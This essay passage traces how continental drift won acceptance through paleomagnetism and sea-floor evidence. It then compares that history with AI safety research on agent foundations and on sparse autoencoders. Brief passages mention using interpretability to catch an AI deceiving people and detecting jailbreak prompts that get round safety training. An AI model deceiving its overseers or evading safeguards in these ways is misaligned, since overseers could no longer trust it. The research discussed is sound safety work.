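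Irving set out to test drift, but Blackett had built his magnetometer for something else, and Runcorn, who led the Cambridge work, at first expected to explain the results by a wandering pole. The idea of testing drift with paleomagnetism was not new. In *Ted Irving's early contributions to paleomagnetism* (2014), Frankel calls it a rediscovery, and in his history of the controversy he traces it to Sahni in India in 1943. The Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton had suggested something similar in 1926.

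A crude version of the Indian test was probably possible in 1930, and would have required little more than postage and some months of a physicist's time. Most of Creer's rocks could not have been measured without a magnetometer like Blackett's, but the Deccan Traps are basalt, which is much more strongly magnetised than sandstone. A shift of 55 degrees would have been visible even with an error of 20. The physicist Chevallier had measured lavas from Mount Etna in 1925, well enough that Irving counts the result among the key data that established the link between the field and the Earth's axis. But nobody in 1930 yet had good evidence for that link, or Fisher's statistics for directions on a sphere, which date from the early 1950s.

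It would probably not have changed many minds. Irving says that in the mid-1960s experts were still declaring his group's much better results wrong. He is a participant with a side to defend, and the doubts had some basis. Rocks can lose their original magnetism and acquire a new one, and the method assumes that the Earth's magnetic field has always lined up with its axis. Most geologists could not judge these problems for themselves.

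### The sea floor and the people who paid for it

The evidence that persuaded most geologists came from the oceans. Irving contrasts the small groups who measured continental rocks with the large, well-funded ones who worked at sea. Much of the money for the work at sea was military. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* calls the US Navy's Office of Naval Research the sole patron of American oceanography for several decades. "Sole" seems a little strong, because the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency created in 1950, gradually added its own money, as National Academies' *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* describes. The Navy wanted to know the terrain and water its submarines would travel through, as Science News explains in *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*.

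Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen, working at what is now the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory in New York, used depth measurements to map the sea floor, and published a map of the Atlantic floor in 1957. A few years earlier, Tharp had noticed a deep valley running along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, which suggested that the floor was splitting there. Heezen at first dismissed this idea because it sounded like continental drift. He later accepted that the floor was splitting, but explained it by an expanding Earth.

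Nobody funded these surveys to test drift. A smaller survey was possible in 1930, since the German ship *Meteor* had crossed the South Atlantic repeatedly with an echo sounder between 1925 and 1927. But mapping ridges through every ocean took many ships and many years, and geologists had no patron willing to fund that work to settle the dispute over drift.

Oreskes thinks the Navy also did harm. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* reports her argument that scientists had laid the groundwork for plate tectonics by the 1930s, and that the theory took decades longer because the Navy kept sea-floor data secret. Secrecy surely slowed some people down, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because some of the most important evidence was either public or did not exist yet. As johnmilsom.online points out, the Japanese seismologist Kiyoo Wadati had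 connected deep earthquakes with ocean trenches before the Second World War. In the 1930s nobody, not even the Navy, had mapped the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

### Hess and the magnetic stripes, 1960 to 1966

Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, had run his ship's echo sounder across the Pacific while serving in the Navy during the war. In 1960 he proposed that new sea floor forms from hot rock rising at the ridges, moves away on both sides, and sinks back into the Earth at the trenches. The continents move with it. Holmes had already proposed that currents carry continents apart, but Hess could explain facts that Holmes did not know. One was that the ocean floor has so little sediment. If sediment had built up at half a centimetre per thousand years for four billion years, it would be 20 kilometres thick, but surveys found less than one kilometre in most places. On Hess's account,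 the floor sinks back into the Earth before more can collect.

Hess wanted to explain the ocean floor, not to test Wegener, although he knew of the magnetic evidence and used it. A geologist could have thought of sea-floor spreading in 1930, but would have had few of the observations that made it more than a guess.

The test came from a pattern in the sea floor's magnetism. In 1955 and 1956 ships towed a magnetometer back and forth off the west coast of North America and found long parallel stripes in which the field was alternately a little stronger and a little weaker than expected. USGS's *Marine magnetic data from twelve cruises of Pioneer and Rehoboth* (2023) lists eleven cruises by the *Pioneer*, which belonged to the civilian Coast and Geodetic Survey, and one by a Navy ship. NOAA's *Coast and Geodetic Survey Ship PIONEER* credits the *Pioneer* with the discovery. Nobody aboard was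 looking for evidence of continental drift, and the stripes were unexplained at first.

Vine and Matthews, at Cambridge, proposed an explanation in 1963. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and a compass would then point south. If new sea floor forms continuously at a ridge, it takes on the field's direction as it cools, and then moves away. The floor would carry stripes of alternating magnetic direction, parallel to the ridge and matching on both sides. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently that year, but journals turned his paper down.

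This prediction was risky because it was numerical. If the floor moves at a steady speed *v* on each side, a stripe that begins at distance *x* from the ridge should have an age of *x*/*v*. Geologists could date the reversals independently, using lava on land. The most recent reversal was then dated to about 700,000 years ago, so at two centimetres a year the first boundary should lie 14 kilometres from the ridge, and the same speed should predict the distances of all the boundaries farther out.

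In 1965 Vine and Wilson tried to calculate the speed of seafloor spreading at a ridge off the Pacific coast, but could not get a constant speed. That November Vine learned that geologists dating lava had found another short reversal, which they named Jaramillo. With the corrected dates, the speed was steady. The error had been in the list of reversals, and Vine had been right not to give up on spreading. In February 1966 he saw a magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the far South Pacific. It was almost perfectly symmetrical. Cores of deep-sea mud showed the same sequence of reversals in their layers.

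Vine and Matthews were deliberately developing a mobilist theory, so the stripes are good evidence that pursuit is valuable. But others had collected most of the data. Maurice Ewing, the director of the Lamont observatory, still thought sea-floor spreading was rubbish in November 1966. He accepted it by the following April, largely because of measurements his own staff had made. None of this work was possible in 1930, because physicists only developed suitable magnetometers in the Second World War, to hunt submarines, and the methods for dating young lavas accurately enough came in the 1950s and 1960s.

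### Faults and plates, 1965 to 1968

The mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments, and long faults join the end of one segment to the start of the next. In 1965 Wilson suggested that the segments had always been where they are now, and that each was producing new sea floor. He called the faults between them transform faults. The obvious alternative was that a fault had pulled apart a ridge that was once continuous. The two explanations imply opposite motion along the fault. Suppose you stand on one side of the fault, looking across it, and the ridge continues further to the right. If the fault pulled apart a continuous ridge, the far side has been moving to the right. If Wilson was right, the floor across the fault, between the two segments, is moving to the left, away from its own ridge segment.

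Earthquake records could settle whether Wilson's prediction was right, because the first jolt at each recording station shows which way the ground slipped. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Lamont, worked out the direction of slip for earthquakes along the ridges and reported in 1967 that it matched the prediction. Wilson was working out what spreading would imply, so he was deliberately pursuing mobilism. Sykes could check the prediction because the United States had set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs in the early 1960s to detect underground nuclear tests. Someone could have drawn Wilson's diagram in 1930, but would have had neither the maps of the ridges nor the seismograms needed to test it.

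Morgan, McKenzie and Parker then combined these results using a theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century. The theorem is that any movement of a rigid piece across the surface of a sphere is a rotation about some axis through the centre. If a plate turns at a rate *ω* on an Earth of radius *R*, a point on it at an angle *θ* from that axis moves at *ωR* sin *θ*. A plate that turns 0.3 degrees in a million years moves at about 3.3 centimetres a year where it is fastest, 90 degrees from the axis, and at half that speed 30 degrees from the axis. Transform faults should also lie along circles around the axis. Morgan checked both predictions in the Atlantic, and they held.

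By then nobody needed to set out to test drift. These men assumed that the surface moves and asked how to describe it. The mathematics had been available to Wegener, and Bullard's 1965 reconstruction of the continents around the Atlantic relied on the same theorem. A patient geologist could have made a rougher fit by hand in 1930 by sliding curved tracings over a globe. Working out the plates would have been harder, because their edges mostly lie under the sea.

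### Agreement on movement before agreement on its cause

Supporters of convection had assumed that currents rising from deep in the mantle push the sea floor apart at the ridges. As the maps improved, this stopped making sense. Ridges surround Africa on three sides, and each is adding new floor between itself and the continent. Africa is not shrinking to make room, so the ridges must be moving away from it, which they can hardly do if each sits above a fixed current. According to Irving, people then set aside models of the mechanism and concentrated on describing the motions. By the mid-1970s most earth scientists had accepted rigid plates, but they were still arguing about how much plates are moved by old, cold floor that sinks and pulls the rest of the plate after it. Most geophysicists now think this pull is the largest force.

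So geologists did not need to find the missing mechanism, the most famous objection to drift, before they accepted the movement. Irving thinks this objection never deserved the importance people gave it, and that the question was always whether one could measure large displacements. That goes slightly too far, because in 1930 the mantle's stiffness seemed to rule out any cause at all. By 1968 the argument from stiffness was much weaker. Geologists still did not know which force mattered most, but people can accept a motion without knowing that when they have measured it in several independent ways.

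### What earlier work on drift had bought

The earlier spending was tiny next to this. Du Toit's Carnegie-funded comparison, published in 1927, strengthened the geological case for drift and helped keep the theory under discussion, but it did not supply the evidence that settled the dispute.

The longitude campaigns were larger, and governments and observatories had other uses for accurate longitudes, but the campaigns could not have tested drift. Astronomers find longitude by timing, and a point on the equator moves about 4.6 metres in a hundredth of a second as the Earth turns. If their times were accurate to a hundredth of a second, a continent moving two centimetres a year would need more than two centuries to move as far as the error. Geodesists eventually measured the movement directly, with radio telescopes, lasers and satellites, but only after geologists had accepted drift.

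Wegener's last expedition hardly counts as spending on drift. A German research fund paid for it, and its main purpose was to study Greenland's weather and ice thickness through a whole year.

The early work on drift was useful. Köppen and Wegener's maps gave Irving a prediction in degrees that he could test. He had learnt about drift at school in 1944 and read Wegener as an undergraduate, which he could not have done if nobody had kept discussing the theory. By about 1970, the ocean surveys would probably have convinced geologists that the sea floor moves, whatever had happened in the 1920s. The early work may therefore have brought the answer forward by several years. That was a worthwhile result for one voyage and a few books, but it is a much smaller contribution than the whole of plate tectonics.

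### A theory's promise and the promise of its experiments

The theory of drift changed little between 1930 and 1955, but its prospects improved enormously because people could measure more. This fits Fischer's general argument that a theory's promise depends on how promising the available experiments are. Philosophers usually ask how promising a theory is, and many of their criteria refer to its ability to solve problems about the world. A theory can solve such problems only if somebody can test what it implies.

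He gives an extreme example from particle physics. The Standard Model leaves out gravity, which becomes important for particles only at extremely high energies. Reaching those energies with present technology would require a collider about 10 billion metres across, roughly a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Physicists can have excellent theoretical reasons to ask what happens at those energies and still have no useful experiment they can do. Fischer separates feasibility from the question of whether an experiment is worth doing, which comes up only for feasible experiments.

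On this view, Berry had a point in 1926 when he called for more facts about the Earth's interior before more discussion, but he should have asked which facts could be obtained at the time. Repeating the longitude measurements every few years was a poor test. Fischer cites the philosophers Ronald Laymon and Allan Franklin, who suggest that people may reasonably repeat an experiment after several failures if no other kind would do and they have some reason to expect better instruments. But drift's supporters had other options, including measuring the magnetism of lava.

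Fischer also argues that an instrument can be worth building because it can help answer several questions, and that an experiment that can detect many kinds of result is more likely to produce a surprise. The history of drift supports both claims. Blackett's magnetometer remained useful after the theory he built it to test had failed, and the *Pioneer*'s magnetometer recorded a pattern that nobody had predicted. A foundation interested in drift in 1935 might have done better to fund improved instruments for measuring rocks than another comparison of fossils, even if it could not have known which instrument would matter.

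One can take this point too far. People can recognise an experiment as a test of a theory only if they have worked out what the theory implies. Blackett had his magnetometer for years before Irving used it to test where India had been.

### The expanding Earth and the ulcer bacterium

People remember drift because it succeeded. Fischer distinguishes between judging research before it starts, using what can be known then, and judging it after the results are in. Later judgement is a useful record of what worked, but it can make a gamble look wiser than it was. To correct for this, we have to look at theories that were in a similar position and failed.

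The theory most similar to drift was that the Earth is expanding. Samuel Warren Carey, an Australian geologist, defended drift before he took up expansion in the 1950s, and he defended expansion until he died in 2002. Like drift, expansion explained the coastlines and fossils but lacked a mechanism. When oceanographers found new seafloor forming along the ridges, their discovery seemed to support expansion too, because a growing planet would crack and fill in this way. Someone in 1960 who admired Wegener's stubbornness had much the same reasons to admire Carey's.

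Nearly all the present ocean floor is less than 180 million years old. If the Earth has expanded since then, and none of this floor replaced older floor, the Earth's whole surface at that time was what is now continent, about 40 per cent of the present area. The radius would have been about 63 per cent of today's. With the same mass, the planet would have been four times as dense, at nearly 22 grams per cubic centimetre, about the density of platinum, and gravity at the surface would have been two and a half times as strong. If the mass was smaller, supporters of expansion have to explain where the rest came from.

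Evidence settled whether the Earth had expanded, and some of it came from methods that had helped drift. Daily growth lines in fossil corals show how many days there were in an ancient year, and hence how fast the Earth was turning. A smaller Earth of the same mass would have turned much faster. The corals limited growth in radius to at most 0.6 millimetres a year, whereas expansion needed 4 to 8 to account for the Atlantic alone. Heezen gave up the expansion theory. Magnetism provided a second check. Two places 2,000 kilometres apart from north to south on one continent differ by 18 degrees of latitude today, but they would differ by more than 28 on a globe with 63 per cent of the radius, and the slope of the magnetic field recorded in old rocks would show the difference. One such measurement put the radius 400 million years ago at 102 per cent of the present one, with an error of about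 3 per cent.

Some of the work on expansion was useful too, since Hess drew on Carey's careful 1958 reconstructions of the continents. Still, Carey spent decades on a false theory, and his career is not the kind people cite to encourage young scientists. Irving concluded from his own career that progress comes from devotion to a single well-defined idea and from noticing when it is becoming a dead end. Carey had that devotion, but the advice is much easier to follow when the chosen idea happens to be right.

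The bacterial theory of ulcers, often listed with drift as a neglected truth, also won acceptance. It too had an anomaly, since most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer. But its supporters could test it quickly. In 1982 Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients, found the bacterium in nearly all those with ulcers, and managed to grow it after leaving some culture plates over the Easter holiday. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture and developed an inflamed stomach. Doctors then gave antibiotics to ulcer patients and found that far fewer of them relapsed. By 1994 a National Institutes of Health expert panel was recommending antibiotics, and Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

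Official advice came twelve years after the first culture, while general acceptance of drift came more than fifty years after Wegener's lecture. The doctors of the 1980s had patients, cheap drugs and a result they could see within a year or so, so they may have moved faster without being any more open-minded than the geologists of the 1920s. Palmer's poor test had held the field up earlier. His failure to find the bacterium in 1954 was as weak a reason to give up the theory as the longitude campaigns' failure to find drift.

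### Why "they rejected Wegener too" is weak evidence

Supporters of unpopular theories often compare themselves with Wegener. *Wegener, Continental Drift, and unaccepted theories*, a page by a critic of the aquatic ape theory, collects examples. According to that theory, human ancestors developed some of their distinctive features during a long period of living in and around water. The writer Elaine Morgan, who supported the theory, made the comparison in a book and many online posts, and the critic counts at least 32 times that another supporter, Marc Verhaegen, made it. Morgan wrote that nobody worth mentioning would listen to Wegener. The critic lists people who did, including Holmes, Argand, Daly and du Toit, and compares supporters who invoke Wegener to an inventor who thinks he must be a genius because people laugh at him as they laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat.

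The critic is right about the logic but gets some of the history wrong. According to the critic, geologists reasonably rejected drift until plate tectonics supplied the missing mechanism. But plate tectonics only described the movement, and geologists accepted it while they were still arguing about the cause. A supporter of the aquatic ape theory could fairly reply that a missing mechanism does not always matter. That reply would not help much, because a series of measurements persuaded geologists, and the aquatic ape theory would need measurements of its own.

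An example with invented numbers shows what is wrong with the comparison. Suppose that people propose 1,000 bold theories, of which 20 are right, and that experts reject half of the right ones and 95 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reject | 10 | 931 | 1.1% |
| Experts accept | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| All theories | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Before anyone knows the experts' opinion, a theory has a 2 per cent chance of being true. If they reject it, the chance falls to 1.1 per cent, even though these experts reject half of all true theories. If they rejected true and false theories equally often, a rejection would leave the chance unchanged. It would raise the chance only if they rejected true theories more often than false ones, and hardly anyone believes that of geologists or doctors.

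The comparison feels stronger than it is because people remember the successes. Ten of the 941 rejected theories end up in textbooks and popular histories, as drift and the ulcer bacterium did, and almost everyone forgets the other 931. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think that rejected theories are usually accepted in the end.

Drift proves that a theory can have a very serious unsolved problem and still be right. Like Lakatos's examples, it cannot show how often that happens. Adding more famous successes would not help, since people remember them because they succeeded. To find out how often, one would have to pick theories by what people knew about them early on, then count how many turned out to be right.

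A better comparison with Wegener would start from the evidence for his theory. Suppose that 8 of the 10 rejected theories that are right have support from several independent kinds of evidence, and that only 40 of the 931 wrong ones do. A rejected theory with such support then has an 8 in 48 chance of being right, or about 17 per cent. That may well be enough to justify a voyage to South America, but five out of six such theories would still be wrong, and in 1960 Carey could have claimed the same kind of support for his own theory.

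## Two speculative AI safety programmes and their unsolved problems

In 1960 a careful geologist could not have been sure that Carey was wrong and the supporters of drift were right. People who study the safety of advanced AI are now similarly unsure whether their own most ambitious programmes, which have serious unsolved problems, will succeed. Two of these programmes have almost opposite problems. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed systems are, and its researchers have theorems but few experiments. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, and its researchers have many experiments but no settled theory of what they are measuring. Supporters of both hope to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

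### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The central claim of agent foundations is that nobody can reliably align a highly capable AI without a much better general understanding of agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, defends this claim in *The Plan* (2021) by comparing alignment to building. Builders needed a science of materials and structures to get from castles to skyscrapers, and could not have done it just by improving stone towers. Wentworth agrees that engineers learn by trial and error, but thinks this won't work for alignment until people can tell whether a trial has brought them closer to the goal.

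The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems MIRI's researchers ran into. It starts with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

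AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, makes the same assumptions. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't appear in any of the environments it considers. But a robot is a small part of the world, and a full description of that world would include the robot and whatever it is about to do.

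Demski and Garrabrant show why this is a problem with the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the ten. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But if it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it gives taking the five a probability of zero. The expected value of taking the five is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it, so the formula divides zero by zero.

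An agent that uses proofs can do even worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the five would earn more than taking the ten, and takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the five and get five dollars, making the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can work this out.

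The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence. So, given enough time, the agent proves that the ten is worthless and takes the five. Thinking longer would not change its choice, because the proof is correct.

The example shows that "choose the action with the best consequences" has no settled meaning for a system that can predict itself. Nobody is likely to build an agent quite like this, and today's AI systems do not choose actions by searching for proofs.

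### What the researchers have solved

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no physical machine can. *Logical Induction* (2016), also from MIRI, presents an algorithm that works without this assumption. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and revises these probabilities as it computes.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the algorithm's probability for the statement is the share's price. For a distant digit of π that nobody has computed, ten cents is a sensible price for "this digit is 7", because all ten digits seem to be equally common. If the algorithm kept pricing such shares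 at thirty cents, a trader could sell them and profit on average. Roughly, the algorithm meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits. An algorithm that meets it also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without paradox. But the standard concerns profits over unlimited time, so it gives little assurance about the prices on any particular day.

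Another result concerns a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player who learns by Bayes's theorem can be confident of learning to predict her opponents only if she gave their actual strategies some probability at the start, a condition called having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the opponents are also learners, because each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about her. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players could predict each other exactly, each would change her move and the predictions would be wrong.

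Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so any fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time and no the other half. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

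A 2016 paper offered a solution to the grain of truth problem using reflective oracles. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote that paper, admit in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it neither stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly, and they now give a correct one. They construct a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could follow, along with the best strategies for players who hold any reasonable beliefs about the set. Even when the players do not know the rules of the game, versions of these strategies end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A computer can approximate these strategies as closely as one likes, but it cannot calculate how close an approximation is.

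*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google researchers, takes this further. Its agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two copies of an AI each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory each copy should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues' agent predicts that its copy will make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this way of choosing is rational.

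Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple explanations will expect such similarities. Suppose each of two agents' programs takes 1,000 bits to describe. A world containing both agents takes about 2,000 bits to describe if their programs have nothing in common, but little more than 1,000 if they run the same program. An agent that favours simple explanations doubles the weight it gives a world for each bit saved, so it gives worlds with similar agents far more weight than it would if it treated the programs as unrelated.

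These results do not yet provide a theory of the robot. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and so still know every consequence of their beliefs, the assumption that logical induction was meant to remove. Part of Meulemans and colleagues' analysis also requires every action to have a nonzero probability. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but it does not explain how an agent certain of its own choice should think about the alternative.

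### MIRI's decision and the programme afterwards

In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to alignment research with more engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders said that this newer work had largely failed. A small agent foundations team carried on until MIRI (2024) announced that it would leave at the end of June. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. MIRI had already made policy and communication its priorities, and it now argues for shutting down the development of the most advanced AI.

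Soares and Yudkowsky were deciding what to pursue, and their stated reason does not imply that the theorems are wrong or that a theory of agents is impossible. In the same announcement, MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar". A geologist in 1930 could set drift aside until physicists knew more about the mantle and lose little by waiting. MIRI's leaders, however, believe that AI companies may build something catastrophic before the theory is ready, in which case even a correct theory could come too late to help. Someone who expects slower progress in AI could agree with them about the mathematics and keep working on it.

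At least one member of the team planned to carry on. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he expected to continue with much the same research. His main question is when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is hard because the agent has to trust a system at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. He also criticised MIRI's secrecy about its research, which he thought had slowed the work considerably by depriving it of feedback.

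In January 2026, Demski reported two papers on this question in *understanding trust project update*. In the first, only a special class of actions changes the agent, and their effects are certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to the situation of a physical machine. *Abram Demski*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE. *Agent Foundations*, an index of LessWrong forum posts, shows activity by others, including an announcement of a 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, a fellowship called Dovetail, and several lines of mathematical work that began outside MIRI. The programme outlived the organisation that started it, but it is now spread among small groups and individuals.

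### Whether the theory connects with trained networks

Critics doubt that these results apply to the AI systems people build. Engineers make a modern AI by training a large neural network on data, rather than by writing in its goals or reasoning. Its behaviour depends on the architecture, the data and the training method, and most of the theory includes none of these. Researchers also developed much of the theory before such networks came to dominate the field.

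The critics add that researchers can already run cheap experiments on somewhat intelligent and goal-directed systems. If a theory of agents has no implications for those systems or for humans, they see little reason to expect it to hold for the first very powerful AI, which may well be a jumble of parts with no clearly separate goal.

Alex Altair, who runs the Dovetail fellowship, has written that he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. He thinks researchers have enough information about agents but don't understand it, and that nobody can yet experiment on really powerful agents. The last point gets weaker as companies build more capable agents. Experiments on less powerful agents might also already reveal errors in a theory about powerful ones.

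Other defenders appeal to history. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and Einstein began with thought experiments. Critics answer that scientists later tested Einstein's ideas against observation, and that people remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. They are right that memory is selective, which is also why Wegener's success is weak evidence for other rejected theories. But most experiments come to nothing too, so the objection isn't specific to theory. It would be more useful to know how often mathematics developed for a particular practical purpose ended up serving it, but neither side has counted.

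Demski and Garrabrant give a more modest defence. They imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's abstract model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run. That is a good reply to the complaint that AIXI is uncomputable, but the theorist still has to show that the explanation carries over to those programs. Demski and Garrabrant accept that making a model more abstract can make it too unlike what it is meant to explain.

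Wentworth partly agrees with the critics. In *The Plan* he counts the gap between theory and practice as part of the problem, and he wants a theory that applies to bacteria, markets and neural networks alike, so that people can check it on existing agents. He thinks MIRI's questions were too narrow. For example, MIRI studied agents that copy themselves by asking what one proof system can prove about its successor, whereas he would start from biological evolution, where there is plenty of data.

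Some researchers are now trying to connect the theory to current AI systems. Meulemans and colleagues note that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, predict actions and observations together, as the ideal agents in their theory do. So far this is an analogy, but it suggests an experiment in which AI models play the cooperation game against exact copies and increasingly different models, to see whether cooperation falls as the theory implies. MATS describes Demski as trying to guess what advice engineers would get from a finished theory, so that people can test it on current systems.

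Agent foundations is hard to score on Lakatos's test of successful new predictions because most of its results are theorems. It is clearly advancing as mathematics, since its researchers now have a solution to a problem that had been open for more than thirty years. But it does not yet seem to have produced a confirmed prediction about a trained network, so there is little by which to judge its contribution to alignment.

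So far, only particular approaches have failed. Searching for proofs is a bad way for an agent to make decisions, and MIRI's leaders lost confidence that their own line of work would succeed in time. Neither fact shows that a general theory of agents is impossible or useless.

Supporters can't use this defence forever. In 2021 Wentworth expected the field to have a workable framework in about five years. In January 2026 Demski still described a formal account of agency and alignment as something researchers might soon have. Missing that forecast wouldn't refute the programme, and Lakatos allowed new programmes decades. But if researchers keep proving theorems without successfully predicting anything about real systems, while those systems become easier to study, the programme will start to look like a degenerating one.

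### How a sparse autoencoder works

Wentworth also hoped to have efficient methods by mid-2022 for extracting the concepts a network uses, which engineers could then apply in interpretability. In 2023, many interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders, which came from older work on representing images and signals rather than from his work.

The central claim of mechanistic interpretability is that a trained network's behaviour comes from computations that people can find and understand. If so, people might be able to look inside an AI to check whether it is deceiving them, instead of relying on its answers. The ambitious version is that people can eventually explain most of what a network does, while a weaker version is that they can find enough inside the network to be useful.

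A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it in each layer. The list is often several thousand numbers long. Many positions in it respond to a mixture of unrelated things, rather than to a single concept as researchers had hoped. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. It can fit in more concepts than the list has positions because only a few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text.

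A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation *x* at one layer. The first half of the autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, called latents, and sets any negative ones to zero. The second half rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction *d* for each latent, in proportion to its value:

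x̂ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small:

(squared distance between *x* and x̂) + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of latents, so the autoencoder leaves most of them at zero, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers choose *λ* to set the balance between the two.

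Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the network stores three concepts as three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. The first direction is (1, 0). The activation (2, 0) could be 2 units of the first concept and none of the others. It could also be 3 units of the first and 1 of each of the others, because the extra units cancel out. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but the first uses 2 units in total and the second uses 5, so the first has a smaller penalty. If only a few concepts are active at once, the simplest description will often be the right one.

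Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language". To test the label, they change the latent's value while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed this latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This was a successful prediction, because they had identified the latent from what activated it before testing how it affected the model's output.

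The method also had anomalies from early on. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions lost a lot of information. A latent that seems to represent a general category can also fail to respond to some members of it, because other latents respond to those members instead. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the resulting latents scored about as well on standard automatic tests of interpretability as latents from trained networks. A latent that is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

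### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a language model's activations. The hard part was recognising kinds of harmful request that were absent from the training examples, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

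The simpler method, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results, and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of request.

A classifier that used only one of the autoencoder's latents could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on the new requests, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information that the task needed.

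Other groups found similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 datasets and found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce or badly labelled data. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested ways of steering what a model writes and found that prompting it worked better than changing its internal activations.

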